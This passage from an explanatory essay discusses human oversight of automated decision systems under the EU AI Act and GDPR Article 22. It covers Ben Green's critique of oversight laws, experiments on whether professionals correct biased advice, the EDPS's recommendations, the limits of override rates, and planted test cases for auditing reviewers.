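The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer in this example to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If the employer has reason to think following the instructions could create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system at work.

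Article 26 lets the employer organise its own resources and sets no minimum time for a review. An employer could give a well-trained recruiter full authority to reverse any ranking, but also assign that recruiter 400 applications to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

It is also unclear exactly which systems the duties cover. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues point out that the duties do not apply to systems intended only for a "preparatory task", and ask how to interpret this exception. A tool that only sorts files can still determine which ones a busy person opens.

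### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, generally bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, lists contractual necessity and explicit consent among the exceptions. If an organisation relies on either, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

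Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes place while the system is running, whether or not anyone complains. Human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR can instead come after the decision, at the request of the person affected, who may have information the system lacked.

The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add an employee who approves everything and then argue that their decisions are not solely automated. The EDPS considers a process automated in effect if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were acting alone. It adds that automated scoring is already a form of decision-making subject to data protection law.

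### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

| Duty | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies |
| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI (AI Act, Article 4) | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
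| Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were in use before those dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, since lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards. But a private company's system already in use on the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. How staff use the system could drift considerably without any change to its design.

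Article 22 may also change. AK Europa reports that the European Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that a draft compromise among member states appeared to have dropped this change. The wider package was still a proposal in mid-November.

### Green's argument against relying on overseers

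The best-known criticism of such laws is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, in which Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and policies. They included the GDPR, a Canadian rule that a human must make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition. His argument has six steps:

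1. Many government algorithms make serious errors, disadvantage some groups or cannot respond to a person's circumstances.
2. Laws let governments use these algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
3. The condition protects the public only if overseers can recognise and correct bad outputs.
4. Most of the research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
5. The condition therefore leaves the faults in place while making the algorithm seem safe enough to adopt.
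6. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the overseer.

The evidence from courts and child-welfare agencies broadly supports the fourth step, if "reliably" is read strictly. Most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. Allegheny County's screeners corrected some wrong scores but missed many others, so their review was useful but not reliable.

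The fifth step also requires that governments adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected, because imperfect oversight could still be better than none. The Indiana and Wisconsin rulings are some evidence for this, since both courts relied on judges' discretion when they allowed risk scores. The sixth step, the moral crumple zone, depends on how a particular employer or court assigns responsibility.

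Green would still allow human oversight and government algorithms, but he would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. An algorithm that violated fundamental rights would be unacceptable even with an overseer.

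### Replies to Green

Green's second step fits the AI Act less well than it fits Article 22 of the GDPR, where a person's involvement can take a decision outside the ban altogether. Human oversight is only one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 14 aims it particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the others. A company therefore could not excuse a badly inaccurate system by pointing to the recruiter who checks it.

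Defenders can also point out that Article 14 obliges providers to design for oversight, which should improve on the screens, training and workloads that overseers had in many studies. In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz said that overseers can be effective if they have enough control over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that suit the role. A provider can influence the first two. But this defence relies on a duty that nobody has yet had to meet. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as a continuing challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough.

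A third reply is that it is valuable to have someone to appeal to. Suppose the software marks down an applicant for a two-year gap in her employment, and she tells the recruiter that she was caring for her father. The recruiter doesn't need to stay vigilant through hundreds of files, because the applicant has pointed out the problem and supplied the missing fact. Green accepts that individual justice sometimes requires human judgement, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

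Appeals help only people who know about the decision and have time to challenge it. AK Europa warns that the proposed GDPR changes would also reduce what organisations must tell people, which would make their rights harder to use. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that a trade union research institute has similar concerns about workers' rights. Uber drivers have requested their own data to defend their rights at work.

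None of these replies refutes Green's proposal, and the EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval of automated systems before use, alongside human oversight. Public review has weaknesses too, since reviewers may have to rely on the vendor's evidence and can't foresee how staff will use a system two years later.

### Do overseers correct biased advice?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested overseers in two of the fields that the AI Act covers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions. Some saw no recommendations, some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system not designed to do so.

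The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. If oversight worked as the law intends, they should have rejected unfair advice more often. The fairer system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the advice. The two findings are compatible, because people can follow fair and unfair advice equally often while rarely following either. For example, recruiters who accept one in five recommendations from both a fair and a biased system act on 20% of the biased advice and discard 80% of the fair advice. Warning them about automation bias would help little, since they already trust themselves more than the software.

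The EDPS adds that the professionals tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. An employer that wants overseers to prevent discrimination therefore has to tell them so and must not reward them for something else.

Explaining a system's recommendations can make people's decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. Other research that the EDPS cites found that simple explanations could reduce overreliance when the task was difficult, so the effect seems to depend on the task and on the explanation.

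Overseers' performance also varies greatly between settings. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while Allegheny County's screeners often investigated cases whose displayed score was too low. The screeners could consult a family's records, but a tester who did not understand a command had much less information. The studies measured different things, but they suggest that overseers do better when they have information of their own.

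### The EDPS's advice to organisations

The EDPS advises that operators must have the authority to override the system and be able to do so without fearing open or unspoken consequences from their employer. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

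Formal authority to override a system isn't enough if staff have targets that discourage them from using it. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian scheme Robodebt compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued demands for repayment. Staff were responsible for checking the notices and could override them, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed notices without a proper review.

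The EDPS recommends giving operators more time for decisions that need more judgement. An operator can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Training should include examples of the system's failures, because research has found that experiencing failures in training can reduce automation bias. It should also explain whether false alarms or missed cases are more serious. For example, a bank that wrongly blocks a payment annoys a customer, but a patient may die if a clinic misses a cancer.

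The EDPS suggests that operators, when they have time, record their own judgement before they see the system's output. An auditor can then compare the two. For example, the log might show that a recruiter wanted to interview an applicant, then rejected them a few seconds after seeing a low score. If the log contained only the rejection, the auditor could not tell this recruiter from one who had doubted the applicant from the start. Article 26 requires the employer to keep the system's automatically generated logs, which may not include the recruiter's first opinion or reasons. The EDPS also wants regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system, whether they have enough time and whether the organisation welcomes disagreement.

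### Why an override rate proves little

Auditors often begin with the share of recommendations that people accept. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This figure doesn't show whether the officers checked the recommendations carefully.

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. Each reviewer overrides 100 recommendations, an override rate of 10%.

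| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 40 | 180 |

Without a reviewer, there would be 100 errors. Reviewer A cuts this to 40, while Reviewer B raises it to 180, which is no better than overriding one case in ten at random. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the two reviewers apart. Setting a minimum rate would not help either, because a reviewer can meet it by reversing decisions that nobody will question.

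The table includes the correct answers, which an employer or a police force usually doesn't have. Either could ask experts to recheck a sample, but if 1% of the recommendations are wrong, the experts would have to recheck about 5,000 cases to find 50 errors.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can test its human overseers by adding cases whose correct answers it already knows. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends as a model. At unpredictable intervals, the software inserts a realistic image of a weapon or other threat into the X-ray of a bag. The screener must respond as if the threat were real, and immediately learns whether they caught it.

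An employer could do the same with invented job applications and deliberately wrong rankings. If it planted 50, Reviewer A would catch about 40 and Reviewer B about 5. Allowing for chance, A's true catch rate would be between roughly 67% and 89%, and B's between roughly 4% and 21%. A test of this size could distinguish A from B, but not a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 70%. The employer would also need to plant correct rankings, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

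Discrimination needs a different test, because a single biased ranking can look reasonable. The employer could plant pairs of equivalent applications, one from a man and one from a woman, with the same scores but in different weeks. If reviewers repeatedly accepted a middling score for the men and overrode it for the women, the results would reveal bias.

The tests have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or good results will mean little. Reviewers may learn to spot the planted cases, or watch more closely because they know tests are coming. The extra attention is welcome while the tests continue, but it makes the results a poor guide to performance after the tests stop. The software must remove each planted case before it affects anyone, such as a real applicant who would lose an interview slot to it.

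Langer and colleagues likewise propose measuring whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, and comparing different designs for oversight. Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require this. The amended AI Act provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply both articles, and the Commission could use them to ask deployers for evidence from planted cases. Green would require such evidence before a government agency could use the algorithm.
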